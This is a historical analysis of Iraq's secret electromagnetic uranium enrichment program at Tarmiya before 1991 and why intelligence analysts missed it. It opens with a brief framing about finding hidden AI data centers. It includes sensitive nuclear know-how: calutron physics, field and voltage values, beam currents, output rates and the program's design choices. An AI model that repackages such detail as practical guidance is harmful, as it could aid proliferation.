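# Why Iraq's electromagnetic uranium enrichment program escaped detection before 1991, and what it implies for finding hidden AI compute

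## What Iraq built and how electromagnetic enrichment works

Between 1982 and January 1991, Iraq ran a secret program to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Its main method was electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which the United States had used to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and had abandoned soon after the Second World War. Iraq built an industrial plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began building a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, farther north. Foreign intelligence agencies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and independent experts all missed the program. UN-mandated inspectors uncovered it in the summer of 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to open its sites.

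The history is also relevant to any agreement to limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence, which would depend on someone being able to find undeclared data centers. Tarmiya is a well-documented case of a large industrial plant, with a very large power supply, whose purpose outsiders failed to recognize.

### Separating uranium with a magnet

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7% of it is the lighter isotope uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share. Uranium with at least 20% uranium-235 counts as highly enriched (HEU), and weapon-grade material has about 90% or more. The two isotopes are nearly identical chemically, so most enrichment methods exploit their mass difference of a little over 1%.

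Gaseous diffusion pushes a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. A gas centrifuge spins a cylinder of the gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift toward the wall. Each step in either process enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant has to link many steps in series. A single pass through EMIS enriches the uranium a lot, but very little material gets through.

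An EMIS machine, or separator, gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates the resulting ions through a voltage, and sends them into a magnetic field at right angles to their path. (The American wartime name was "calutron," from California University cyclotron.) The voltage V gives every ion of charge q the same energy, so ½mv² = qV. The field B then pushes each ion sideways with a force qvB and bends its path into a circle, for which qvB = mv²/r. Eliminating the speed v leaves the radius:

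r = (1/B) × √(2mV/q)

Everything on the right is the same for both isotopes except the mass m. The heavier ions therefore swing slightly wider.

The paths of uranium-235 and uranium-238 differ only slightly in a separator like Iraq's. The first-stage separators at Tarmiya had a beam radius of 1.2 meters. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by Davis and Kay, who had both served on the inspection teams, gives the nominal ion energy as 35 kiloelectronvolts, which corresponds to an accelerating voltage of 35 kilovolts. With those values, the formula for the beam radius gives a magnetic field of about 0.35 tesla, about 7,000 times the Earth's. Because the radius varies with the square root of the mass, the 1.3% difference in mass between the isotopes produces a difference of only 0.6% in radius, or between 7 and 8 millimeters. After half a turn each ion is a full diameter from where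 it started, so the gap doubles to about 15 millimeters, which is wide enough for separate collectors to catch the two beams.

The ions in the beams repel one another, so the beams spread and overlap, which prevents a single pass from yielding nearly pure uranium-235. Iraq therefore planned two stages, using machines named after their beam radius in centimeters. The R120 would enrich natural uranium to 18% uranium-235, and the smaller R60 would enrich that product to 93%.

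### What seventy machines could make

A separator's beam current determines its output, because the current measures how many ions arrive each second. An R120 was meant to run four beams of 150 milliamps each, or 0.6 amps in total. That is about 3.7 billion billion ions a second, which together weigh about 1.5 milligrams. Running continuously, the machine would collect a little under 4 kilograms of uranium a month.

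Iraq's design assumed that each separator would run 55% of the time, which lowers its monthly total to about 2 kilograms of uranium, nearly all of it uranium-238, with about 14 grams of uranium-235. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, calculates that 70 such machines would collect almost 12 kilograms of uranium-235 a year. If the second stage lost nothing, that would make about 13 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. An inspection report that the United Nations circulated in 1991 gave a slightly higher planned yield for the full plant, 15 kilograms a year at the same availability. Iraq had set 15 kilograms as its goal quantity, and Davis and Kay estimated that a bomb would need roughly that much.

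On these figures, a single R120 would need more than 80 years to collect the uranium-235 for one weapon, so EMIS is useful for bomb-making only if scores of large machines are built and kept running. Output is proportional to both current and running time, so a plant that reaches half the planned current for half the planned time makes a quarter of the planned output. Most of the later argument about the danger Tarmiya posed concerns the current and running time its machines could achieve.

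Output also depends on the feed. Uranium enriched to 2.5% holds about three and a half times as much uranium-235 as natural uranium, so the same beams would deliver correspondingly more of it. Iraqi planners expected each plant to produce 40 to 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year from such feed. They looked abroad for low-enriched uranium outside IAEA control in the late 1980s, but the inspectors concluded that they had failed to get any.

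### The American precedent

Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at the University of California built the first calutron in 1941, around the magnet of an old cyclotron. The managers of the Manhattan Project knew that an electromagnetic plant would need more labor and electricity than rival methods, but they chose to build one because the process had been shown to work and each section of the plant could start producing as soon as it was built. The plant, Y-12 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, grew to more than 1,100 calutrons in two stages, called alpha and beta, and employed more than 22,000 people.

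Y-12's magnet coils shorted out within weeks of the first tests in November 1943, and General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had the magnets sent back to the factory for cleaning and rewinding. Breakdowns continued for months, but Y-12 delivered its first weapon-grade uranium in June 1944. Even when the process ran well, only about one part in 5,800 of the uranium that went in came out as finished product. After postwar tests showed that the gaseous diffusion plants could do all the enrichment by themselves, Groves shut down all but one of the remaining beta tracks in December 1946.

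The United States dropped calutrons because it had a more efficient method, but efficiency matters less to a state that has no alternative and wants enough uranium for a few bombs. In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, Thorne (1992), who had led one of the inspection teams, responded to people who called EMIS obsolete by arguing that computers and 46 years of work on particle accelerators could transform the method, "providing economy is not a prime objective." Iraq's machines, which the Iraqis called "Baghdadtrons," only partly support this argument. Albright judged aspects of them, especially the magnets, more advanced than the wartime originals, but the ion sources kept failing, according to operating records.

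### Why Iraq chose it

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start up. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium, which can be used in a bomb instead of enriched uranium. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who later led the enrichment program, told inspectors that the program could not have gone ahead without the attack. This account suits Jafar, but it is incomplete. Iraqi scientists were already evaluating enrichment methods before the raid, and Khidhir Hamza, another senior official in the nuclear program, dated the first EMIS-related work to the 1970s. The raid turned an existing interest into a funded program under strict secrecy.

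An Iraqi evaluation in the second half of 1981 ranked EMIS first and gaseous diffusion second, and judged centrifuges too difficult for the time being. Albright lists several reasons EMIS came first. Much of the American technology was in the open literature, and the basic problems looked straightforward to master. The main equipment and the software were not on international export control lists, and Iraqi workshops could make the prototypes themselves. Each separator worked independently, so one breakdown would not stop the others. The machines were also large and stationary, which suited inexperienced engineers better than centrifuge rotors spinning at very high speed.

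Other accounts are consistent with this and add further factors. *Nuclear*, a 2004 volume by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the US-led invasion, gives the open literature and the skills of Iraqi staff as the deciding factors. Davis and Kay stress cheap electricity, since Iraq's large hydroelectric capacity stood idle much of the time. They also report that the Iraqis turned away from gaseous diffusion partly because they feared buying the supplies would attract foreign attention.

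The evaluators knew that EMIS would take a long time to develop, cost a lot, need many workers and waste uranium. They accepted these drawbacks because it was a method they could understand, build and equip without asking anyone's permission. Analysts abroad who judged enrichment methods by efficiency would have ranked them differently.

### From prototypes to plants

In January 1982 Iraq set up an Office of Studies and Development inside its Atomic Energy Commission, with Jafar in charge. Progress was slow, and the first separator at Tuwaitha, the R40, did not separate uranium until January 1986. Its beam was about one milliamp. Three R100 machines and an R50 followed in 1987 and began enriching in the spring of 1988.

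By then Iraq had already committed to building factories. In April 1987 it signed a contract with a Yugoslav firm for several dozen buildings at Tarmiya, at about $110 million, and set aside another $55 million for chemical recovery buildings and the power station. Late that year it decided to copy the whole plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers northwest of Baghdad, using the Tarmiya drawings and only Iraqi builders. According to Albright, Iraq wanted a second site that might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the first. The Iraq Survey Group likewise describes Ash Sharqat as a replacement for Tarmiya if that plant were lost, and as extra capacity if it were not. According to Iraq, it formally decided to build a weapon in 1988, with the first one due by the summer of 1991.

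Tarmiya was to hold 90 separators, 70 of them R120s and 20 R60s. A schedule from around the end of 1988 set out five phases for installing the R120s, between November 1989 and February 1993. The planners at first intended to alternate between the two plants, equipping half of Tarmiya and then half of Ash Sharqat. They dropped this plan in early 1990 because Ash Sharqat was remote and short of housing, and Tarmiya alone already had too few trained people. Under the new plan, Ash Sharqat would remain an empty shell until the mid-1990s.

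Estimates of the size of Iraq's effort vary considerably. Albright puts the cost of all its enrichment work at more than $1 billion. Davis and Kay estimate that the entire nuclear program cost perhaps $5–10 billion and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, while the Iraq Survey Group puts personnel at several thousand.

### What existed in January 1991

When coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiya, eight of the 90 separators were in place, all of them R120s installed between February and September 1990. The schedule called for 24 by then. Workers had started on the next line of 17 in July but had finished none of them, and no R60s were installed, so the plant had no second stage. Ash Sharqat's buildings were 80–90% complete, but it had no separators and never enriched any uranium.

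The eight machines worked badly. The collected current was often 100 milliamps per beam or less, compared with the planned 150. In their best month, November 1990, they produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4%. That contained about 6 grams of uranium-235, roughly 5% of the approximately 115 grams they would have collected at design performance.

Iraq declared about 685 grams of enriched uranium from Tarmiya. Albright gives its average enrichment as 4% and the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* gives 3%, while Davis and Kay report some 600 grams at 4%. The prototypes at Tuwaitha had made about 640 grams at an average of 7.2%. Together, the two sites produced around 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium over three years, containing some 70 grams of uranium-235. A goal quantity of weapon-grade uranium would have contained about 14 kilograms of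 uranium-235.

Only 7.3 grams of the Tuwaitha output was enriched above 20%, including a very small amount at just over 40%. All of it came from the R50 in 1989, when the operators sacrificed almost all the quantity to raise the enrichment. Hamza told Albright that this was a trick to quiet critics of Jafar's program, which was far behind schedule. The production records fit that account, since they show HEU only in one short period. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* reports that the IAEA found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material by any method.

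### How close Tarmiya came to a bomb's worth

Davis and Kay put Iraq "just 18-30 months away" from having enough material for a bomb. Counted from the bombing in January 1991, that means between mid-1992 and mid-1993. They had met the Iraqi engineers and thought highly of them, and they believed the staff had solved the important problems on the prototypes. But they acknowledged that nobody knew whether Iraq could have brought all 70 first-stage machines up to design performance. Their article also gives a reason for caution, reporting that the ion sources in one Tarmiya separator were approaching 100 milliamps, but at an availability of only 15–25%.

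In 1991, Iraq declared that the R100 machines at Tuwaitha had reached an availability of 35%. Inspectors first took this to mean the share of time the machines ran at full output. Albright found, from monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized in Baghdad in September 1991, that the Iraqis meant the share of a run in which the collectors were open and catching uranium, however weak the beam. They did not count time between runs.

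The difference is large. In November 1990, one of their best months, the three R100s made 26 runs, only 14 of which collected any material. Availability was about 35%, but the yield was 44 grams, which the machines would have collected in 19% of the month at design current. Over the whole of 1990 they produced about 360 grams, whereas 35% of full output would have been 900 grams. Treating the 55% in the Tarmiya output calculation as a share of the calendar month likewise overstates that plant's output.

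Albright then calculated the earliest possible dates, assuming that every separator would work as designed and correcting only for installation delays. With low-enriched feed, Tarmiya could have produced its first 15 kilograms in the first half of 1992. With natural uranium, that would have taken until between mid-1993 and January 1994. Davis and Kay's range falls between those two results, so their estimate would hold only if nearly everything went right. Albright thought the real dates would have been at least a year or two later. Without improvements, the finished plant might have made only a few kilograms a year.

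Albright's later dates are better supported because they are based on what the machines did month by month, while the early estimates relied on design figures and on Jafar's assurances that the start-up problems were mostly solved. Low-enriched feed would have brought the date forward, but Iraq's only stock was about 1.8 tonnes from Italy. It was under IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections meant to detect any diversion to weapons, and Iraq never diverted it. With natural uranium as feed, Tarmiya would have produced enough enriched uranium for a first bomb in the mid-1990s.

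The American experience is some evidence against so late a date, since Y-12 went from rusted magnets to weapon-grade uranium in about seven months. But Y-12 had hundreds of machines to learn on and a workforce Iraq could not match. Albright, too, thought Iraq would have overcome its problems given enough time and money. The Iraqi leadership was not prepared to wait, and in mid-August 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, it ordered a crash program to extract HEU from the safeguarded fuel of its research reactors and build a weapon within six months.

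## What intelligence agencies and outside experts expected

American and British analysts considered this shortcut in the autumn of 1990. They knew about the reactor fuel, because Iraq had declared it and IAEA inspectors checked it, but not about the separators at Tarmiya. When they estimated how soon Iraq could make its own bomb material, they assumed it would use another method, usually the gas centrifuge.

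### The estimates from 1979 to April 1991

In October 1979, about two years before Iraq ranked its enrichment options, analysts from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote the Director of Central Intelligence's assessment *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options*. They warned that their evidence was fragmentary and their judgments largely speculative. They had no hard evidence that Iraq had decided to acquire nuclear weapons, but they believed it wanted the ability to do so. They thought its main obstacle would be getting fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. They saw four ways Iraq could get it: diverting the HEU that France was due to supply as reactor fuel, producing it at home, taking plutonium from future power reactors, or acquiring it abroad. For home production, they considered a plutonium reactor and a centrifuge plant, and thought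 Iraq was very unlikely to build either before the late 1980s.

These analysts predicted that Iraq would avoid any conspicuous breach of safeguards, gather skills under cover of its peaceful program, and favor a secret, unhurried weapons effort. Iraq did roughly that, but it used an enrichment method they had not listed.

The CIA assessed Iraq's program again in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* in June 1983, two years after the Osirak raid. By then Jafar's office had been working on EMIS for almost a year and a half. The CIA analysts saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program," though they thought the raid had made Iraq more careful about secrecy. They thought only a few routes had any chance of giving Iraq bomb material by the late 1980s or early 1990s: rebuilding Osirak, or building another research reactor, a production reactor or a power reactor. All of these would make plutonium and need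 foreign help. The analysts suspected that Iraq was researching laser enrichment but did not expect it to produce usable material in the foreseeable future.

Censors removed much of this paper before its release, so the absence of EMIS from the remaining text proves little by itself. The list of reactors is better evidence, because the analysts presented it as complete and it does not include domestic enrichment. They also doubted that Iraq could hide the construction of a reactor for long, given the size of the site and the number of people and amount of material involved. Iraq later built several dozen buildings at Tarmiya and kept their purpose hidden until 1991.

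The next major judgment was the November 1989 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the formal joint view of the US agencies. Its key passage appears in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (1991), which John Kriese prepared for a closed briefing on 24 April 1991. Kriese headed the DIA's nuclear energy division and chaired the interagency committee on foreign nuclear programs. According to the NIE, Iraq could probably develop a nuclear device by the mid-to-late 1990s with foreign technical assistance. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy dissented, saying the late 1990s was the earliest possible date even with such help. The agencies considered a weapon within two to four years highly unlikely, because Iraq would need both substantial foreign assistance and a secret source of weapon-grade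 material. Iraq's own schedule called for installing the first separators at Tarmiya in the same month as the estimate.

In early 1990 Western authorities uncovered and stopped Iraqi attempts to buy centrifuge parts from German and Swiss companies. A sting operation at London's Heathrow airport intercepted a shipment of capacitors well suited to firing the detonators of a nuclear weapon. Kriese called the shipment the first direct evidence that Iraq was designing one.

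Iraq's invasion of Kuwait that August made these estimates relevant to a possible war. In September the British Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which prepares assessments for ministers, judged that without significant outside help Iraq would need at least three years to set up production of fissile material and another year to make enough for one device. The committee thought Iraq could not have three or four weapons before 1995. The JIC had assumed Iraq was using only centrifuges, according to the Iraq Inquiry, which later examined Britain's role in the 2003 invasion. The committee repeated its judgment in December. It also considered a crash program using the safeguarded reactor fuel and saw some signs that Saddam Hussein might have authorized one, but it believed the technical problems would be almost impossible to overcome in the time available.

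The US agencies addressed the same danger in a November 1990 paper, which Kriese paraphrased in his notes. They concluded that Iraq had enough safeguarded material for at least one device and the equipment to recover the HEU from the fuel, but had probably not finished a workable bomb design. Except for the possibility of a crash program, they reaffirmed the previous year's NIE. Both governments had identified the plan that Iraq had adopted in August. They could do so because the plan depended on material whose existence and quantity they already knew.

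Experts outside government had similar expectations. In the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Program* (1990), Marvin Feuerwerger, a former Pentagon official, admitted that nobody outside the Iraqi leadership knew exactly how far the program had got. He estimated that a sophisticated capability was several years away, and listed Iraq's purchases of computerized lathes for making centrifuges among the open questions. *Hyping the Iraqi bomb* (Albright and Hibbs, March 1991) objected to President George H. W. Bush's suggestion that Iraq might be only months from a bomb. According to CNS's *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*, a digest of press reports by a nonproliferation research center in California, their companion article put Iraq five to ten years from nuclear weapons, called its program primitive, and named centrifuge technology as the program's major goal. Albright later reconstructed the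 electromagnetic program in more detail than almost anyone else, so the companion article is useful evidence of what a well-informed specialist could miss.

When Kriese briefed Congress in April 1991, the war was over and Iraq had not yet admitted to any enrichment program. His notes list only two nuclear locations that the agencies had known of in 1989–90: Tuwaitha, with its reactors and laboratories, and Al Qaim, where Iraq extracted uranium from phosphate ore. During the war the agencies added several suspect sites: two areas for testing high explosives, a "suspect research center" in Baghdad, an unidentified production facility at Mosul and a "suspect centrifuge production facility" at Samarra. The released text mentions neither Tarmiya nor EMIS, though parts of it remain secret. The DIA believed that bombing had pushed Iraq's ability to make a bomb from its own material "back to the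 next century." Two months later, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying separator parts.

The dates in these estimates were more accurate than the reasoning behind them. The JIC's figures implied that Iraq would have the material for a first device in late 1994, and the earliest date in the NIE was the mid-1990s. Albright's reconstruction gives much the same date for Tarmiya. The agreement is a coincidence, because the JIC was timing a centrifuge plant that Iraq was far from completing. Anyone planning to inspect or bomb Iraq's enrichment plant also needed to know what kind of plant to look for, and a correct date didn't help with that.

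### Why analysts dismissed EMIS

The reasoning against EMIS is known mainly from accounts published after inspectors had found the program. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that American analysts had discounted calutrons because they had proved inefficient and slow in wartime. Davis and Kay wrote that the method "always had seemed an unpromising basket," and that some experts found Iraq's heavy reliance on it hard to believe even as the evidence came in. The usual objections were that EMIS was obsolete and needed too much labor, electricity and uranium for what it produced. These objections made sense for the United States once it had diffusion plants, but they apply much less to Iraq.

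Electromagnetic enrichment was obsolete for countries with better options, but Iraq could not buy anything better openly. The method's age even had some advantages. *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article from the summer of 1991, describes a 1958 book that explained how calutrons worked, which parts had troubled the wartime engineers and how to solve those problems. Vacuum pumps that had seemed gigantic in 1945 were also ordinary equipment for semiconductor and optics manufacturers by the 1980s. The article goes too far in calling Iraq's enrichment rapid and efficient, since Tarmiya fell far short of its design, but it is right that an old, published method can be easier for a newcomer than a modern, restricted one.

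Tarmiya's 90 planned separators would have needed about 1,800 people at the staffing ratio of Y-12, which had 22,000 employees and more than 1,100 calutrons, or roughly 20 employees per machine. That is a small part of the workforce that Davis and Kay estimate for Iraq's whole nuclear program. Iraq's difficulty was finding enough trained people. The labor objection was therefore a good reason to expect the program to run late, but weak evidence that Iraq would not try.

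Electricity was even less of an obstacle, given Iraq's idle hydroelectric capacity. Specialists also did not consistently rule out methods that use a lot of power. According to an article summarized by CNS, in January 1991 an American nuclear specialist studied diagrams of a suspected site beside hydroelectric plants in northern Iraq and suggested that it might be a centrifuge or gaseous diffusion plant. Diffusion, like EMIS, needs enormous amounts of electricity, so power demand alone cannot explain why the specialist did not suggest EMIS.

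Electromagnetic enrichment wastes uranium, but Iraq had plenty. According to the Iraq Inquiry, it imported ore in the late 1970s and was self-sufficient by the mid-1980s, thanks to the phosphate deposits that supplied Al Qaim. At Y-12's wartime ratio of one part of product to 5,800 parts of feed, 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium would take 87 tonnes of uranium. Much of the feed that misses the collectors stays inside the machine, where workers can recover it and use it again. Recovering it is dirty and laborious, but feasible for a government that wants one or two bombs a year.

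The objection that EMIS was slow had more substance. Even after the discovery, *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek*, a September 1991 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the calutron revelations alarming but found no sign that Iraq would have avoided serious difficulties in moving from a pilot stage to large-scale production. The operating records later supported this assessment. But expecting a plant to perform badly, and so to delay a bomb, is no reason to assume that the plant does not exist.

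Davis and Kay say an important reason analysts underestimated EMIS was that they had not allowed for improvements in control, manufacturing and spare-parts tracking. EMIS works in batches. Operators load a separator with uranium, pump out the air, run the beams, then stop to remove the product and clean and repair the parts. Output therefore depends on how steadily the beams run and how quickly the crew can restart. The Iraqis used microprocessors and fiber-optic links for control, and computer-assisted manufacturing to make parts. At Tarmiya, a bar-code system tracked spares and generated new orders.

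The beam's radius varies with the square root of the accelerating voltage, so a 1% rise in voltage increases the radius by about 0.5%. In an R120, that adds 6 millimeters to the radius and moves the beam 12 millimeters at the collector, where only about 15 millimeters separate the two isotopes. A 1% drift in the magnetic field would move the beam about 24 millimeters. Voltage and field must therefore both stay constant to well within 1% for many hours, which was much easier with the electronics of the 1980s than with those of 1943.

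How much Iraq gained from these improvements is less certain. Davis and Kay say they raised the share of time in operation above 50%, but the monthly reports that Albright analyzed show nothing close to that in useful output. Ion sources were the main problem, and better control electronics alone do not make them reliable. The analysts were wrong to treat 1945 performance as a ceiling, even though Iraq had not yet exceeded it.

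### Three errors that had different causes

Several mistakes lie behind the phrase "they missed EMIS," and they need different remedies.

Analysts left EMIS off the list of methods Iraq might use. The 1979 and 1983 papers list routes to a bomb without it, and the specialist who looked at the site beside the hydroelectric plants in 1991 named two other enrichment methods. This omission matters from the start because analysts choose which purchases and buildings to watch for based on the routes they have in mind. Someone who has never thought of EMIS has no reason to wonder about an order for very large iron castings. The omission would have been easy to correct, since histories of the Manhattan Project describe the process.

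Some analysts apparently considered EMIS and underrated it, since the New York Times account says that they discounted the possibility. Davis and Kay instead write of "overlooking" it. The two accounts may describe different people, and the released estimates do not show how many belonged to each group. Those who considered and rejected EMIS had judged it as a way to enrich uranium in general, but they should have asked, as Iraq's own evaluators did in 1981, whether it was a good way for Iraq, given what Iraq could buy, build and afford.

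Analysts also had strong evidence that Iraq was working on centrifuges, and they concluded that this was its enrichment method. Two German centrifuge specialists, Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse, had advised the Iraqis in the 1980s. The German company H&H Metalform had sold Iraq machines for shaping centrifuge rotors, and a Swiss company had taken an order for centrifuge parts made of maraging steel, an unusually strong alloy. After the war, inspectors found that Iraq had bought more than anyone had realized. Davis and Kay report 300 tons of aluminum alloy tubing for centrifuge housings, enough for 2,500 machines, and magnet parts for 10,000 centrifuge motors. One imported metal-forming machine came with fittings made specifically for centrifuge work. Iraq had also successfully tested two centrifuges with carbon-fiber rotors. Those who expected centrifuges were right that Iraq wanted them,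 but it had made much more progress on electromagnetic enrichment.

Evidence of one enrichment method reveals little about whether a second exists. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Iraq would buy centrifuge parts whether it was working only on centrifuges or also on EMIS, so the purchases left the odds about the same. They would count against EMIS if Iraq could afford only one method, but nobody had good grounds to assume that. Iraq was rich in oil, and its obvious model, the Manhattan Project, had built electromagnetic and diffusion plants at the same time. The purchases also confirmed that Iraq wanted enriched uranium, which was a reason to search for other routes to it.

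The centrifuge assumption also affected how officials interpreted later evidence. In 1990 the US Commerce Department blocked the sale of vacuum pumps to Iraq because customs officials had concluded that Iraq could use them in its centrifuge program. After the discovery of the electromagnetic program, according to CNS, US officials believed that Iraq had wanted the pumps for calutrons. During the war, analysts thought that Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant.

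Iraq began importing centrifuge equipment only in the late 1980s, so those purchases cannot explain why the lists of 1979 and 1983 omitted EMIS, though they probably made it harder for anyone to add the method later. Britain's assessment seems to have changed quickly once fuller information became available after the war. By July 1991 the JIC knew that Iraq had investigated four enrichment methods and had made the most progress with EMIS.

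### Thin intelligence and the tilt toward Iraq

A simpler explanation is that the agencies had too little information. Analysts said so themselves in the 1979 memorandum and in the JIC's assessment of July 1991, which conceded that Britain's lack of intelligence left room for unpleasant surprises. Only two nuclear locations were known in 1989–90, although the program employed thousands of people. The strongest evidence is that the agencies also missed sites of the kind they were expecting, which a mistaken preference for centrifuges cannot explain. Iraq was preparing to manufacture centrifuges at a nuclear site called Furat. In October 1991 the Pentagon acknowledged that allied aircraft had never attacked it because planners had taken it for a general industrial plant, according to Reuters' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

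Even so, poor collection and mistaken expectations made each other worse. When information is scarce, analysts rely more on their prior beliefs to interpret it, and those beliefs also guide what they try to collect next. The misread vacuum pumps show that some evidence of the electromagnetic program did reach Western officials, so more evidence of the same sort would not necessarily have helped.

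The political explanation is that the United States leaned toward Iraq during the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88. Davis and Kay suggest that this tilt may have helped the Iraqis, as may the IAEA's annoyance with Israel over the 1981 Osirak raid. US trade policy was also permissive. Between October 1986 and August 1990, the Commerce Department approved about 500 licenses, worth $728 million, for exports with both civilian and military uses. In one case it approved a large computer for an Iraqi military research complex four years after the Defense Department had blocked the delivery. According to CNS, the United States and Israel also stopped sharing nuclear intelligence after the Osirak raid and resumed only in 1990, so Washington lacked the views of the government most worried about an Iraqi bomb.

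The American tilt toward Iraq explains what Iraq could buy better than it explains what analysts believed. The 1979 memorandum omitted EMIS before the war with Iran had begun. Independent experts, who had no policy to protect, also expected centrifuges. Judging by their reported findings, the Israelis did too, though they had no sympathy for Iraq. When intelligence sharing resumed, they told the Americans about Iraqi centrifuge production, including 26 outer casings. Stronger evidence comes from the autumn of 1990, when the United States was preparing to fight Iraq and Bush was publicly warning of an Iraqi bomb. Analysts had every incentive to find a hidden enrichment plant, yet the agencies reaffirmed the old estimate. They could not have recruited new sources inside the program in five months, but they had time to reconsider which enrichment methods Iraq might be using.

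Political favor therefore looks like a contributing cause at most. Analysts knew little about particular sites largely because they had little intelligence, and they misread even the clues they had because they expected centrifuges. Someone with different expectations could learn more from a small clue. As early as 1979, a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had inferred that Iraq was interested in calutrons.

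## A physicist's 1979 inference that Iraq wanted calutrons

The physicist was André Gsponer, who was working on a CERN experiment called NA10. According to *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer and Hurni, 1995), an Iraqi engineer visited Klaus Freudenreich, the colleague in charge of the experiment's magnet, in the spring of 1979. The engineer wanted to know everything about the magnet, including details of its construction, and said he was thinking of using one like it to store energy.

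That explanation did not fit. A magnet stores energy in its field only while current flows through its coils. Current can circulate for a very long time in a superconducting coil, which has no resistance, but NA10's magnet had ordinary copper coils, whose resistance would turn the stored energy into heat within seconds.

Freudenreich mentioned the visit to Gsponer, who looked for a use that did fit. The magnet was about 4 meters across and almost 5 meters long. Its cross-section resembled a cut orange, with six steel wedges around an axis and six open gaps between them. This layout magnetized a large volume of air with as little steel as possible. Gsponer knew that the designers of Y-12, the wartime calutron plant, had also tried to save steel by setting 96 calutrons in an oval, alternating magnets and vacuum tanks so that the magnetic field ran around a closed loop. An oval shrunk to a ring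 of six tanks would look much like the NA10 magnet. Gsponer concluded that the engineer was most probably interested in electromagnetic isotope separation.

The engineer had also told Freudenreich that he was sent by Jafar Dhia Jafar, who later headed Iraq's enrichment program. Jafar had trained in Britain as a particle physicist and published 12 papers on experiments at Birmingham and CERN between 1967 and 1976. He had worked with Freudenreich at CERN before returning to Baghdad in 1975, and by 1979 he was vice chairman of Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission. Calutrons are built from ion sources, high-voltage supplies, vacuum chambers and large magnets, all of which are used in particle physics, so for someone with Jafar's training they were a more natural way to enrich uranium than centrifuges.

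### How much the visit proved

Freudenreich, who had talked to the engineer, confirmed the visit but said it had no particular significance, because the engineer had received only published information. To his knowledge, the engineer saw neither the original drawings nor the special processes CERN had developed to make the magnet. Freudenreich spoke anonymously to the journalist Suren Erkman, who published the story in the *Journal de Genève* in April 1995. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) includes an English translation.

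Erkman's article and Gsponer both report the visit, but only Gsponer mentions energy storage, the suspicious part of the story. He heard that detail second-hand and published it 16 years later. His accounts also vary. The 1995 report describes one engineer, while *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer, 2001) describes several engineers approaching Freudenreich repeatedly. He also became more confident, calling calutrons the most probable explanation in 1995 and the only plausible one in the 2008 preface.

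Specialists disagreed about whether the magnet could have been useful for enrichment. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate at CERN, wrote to the newspaper that the magnet's design was "of no conceivable interest for calutrons" and that Gsponer had invented the connection. Much of his letter is a personal attack, and the technical claim is too strong. The field in NA10's gaps weakened in proportion to distance from the axis, and physicists had already shown that a field of this shape could focus the beams in a separator. A Russian separator at the Arzamas-16 weapons laboratory used such a field.

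Isaac Chavet, who had worked on Israel's isotope separators, gave a more careful objection in a letter to Gsponer. He admired the magnet but thought that it would be very difficult to adapt and that a battery of such machines could be awkward and expensive to run. He thought Oak Ridge's closed loop, or Iraq's modification of it, was still the simplest and best design. Iraq evidently agreed, since it never used the NA10 layout. That is only weak evidence against Gsponer's inference, because a team at an early stage would naturally look at designs it later rejected.

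The visit would have looked routine to someone who did not already suspect EMIS. CERN welcomed visitors from any country and was famous for its magnets. Jafar was a former colleague with friends there, and could have wanted a large magnet for research. The engineer might simply have known little about energy storage.

If one in a hundred such inquiries concerned enrichment, and a visitor with something to hide was ten times as likely to give an explanation that didn't fit, the odds after hearing one would still be about ten to one against enrichment. Gsponer started from a higher probability than one in a hundred because he knew how Y-12 had arranged its magnets and had been reading about the military uses of accelerators since 1978.

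A few years later, Jafar made a request that was just as ambiguous. He asked to borrow separated isotopes from Oak Ridge, and Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited Iraq in 1982, passed the request on to the US Department of Energy. American officials refused because they did not want to be seen helping Iraq. Gsponer interprets the request as an attempt to build a link with the laboratory, which still ran a few wartime calutrons. That is possible, but Jafar had used separated isotopes in ordinary physics experiments since the late 1960s, and Wilson saw no conceivable use for the requested ones in a bomb program. Wilson knew Jafar and had looked for signs of weapons work, yet in a 1991 article he called Iraq's uranium separation a "huge surprise."

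Khidhir Hamza, the former Iraqi nuclear official, provides better support for Gsponer's inference. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* (Albright and O'Neill, 1999) quotes him as saying that Iraq searched in the 1970s for computer programs to design EMIS magnets and found two or three at CERN. According to Hamza, Jafar brought home CERN's whole program library, and others whom Iraq later sent to CERN returned with more on tape. The programs ran on a different make of computer, so the Iraqis had to adapt them.

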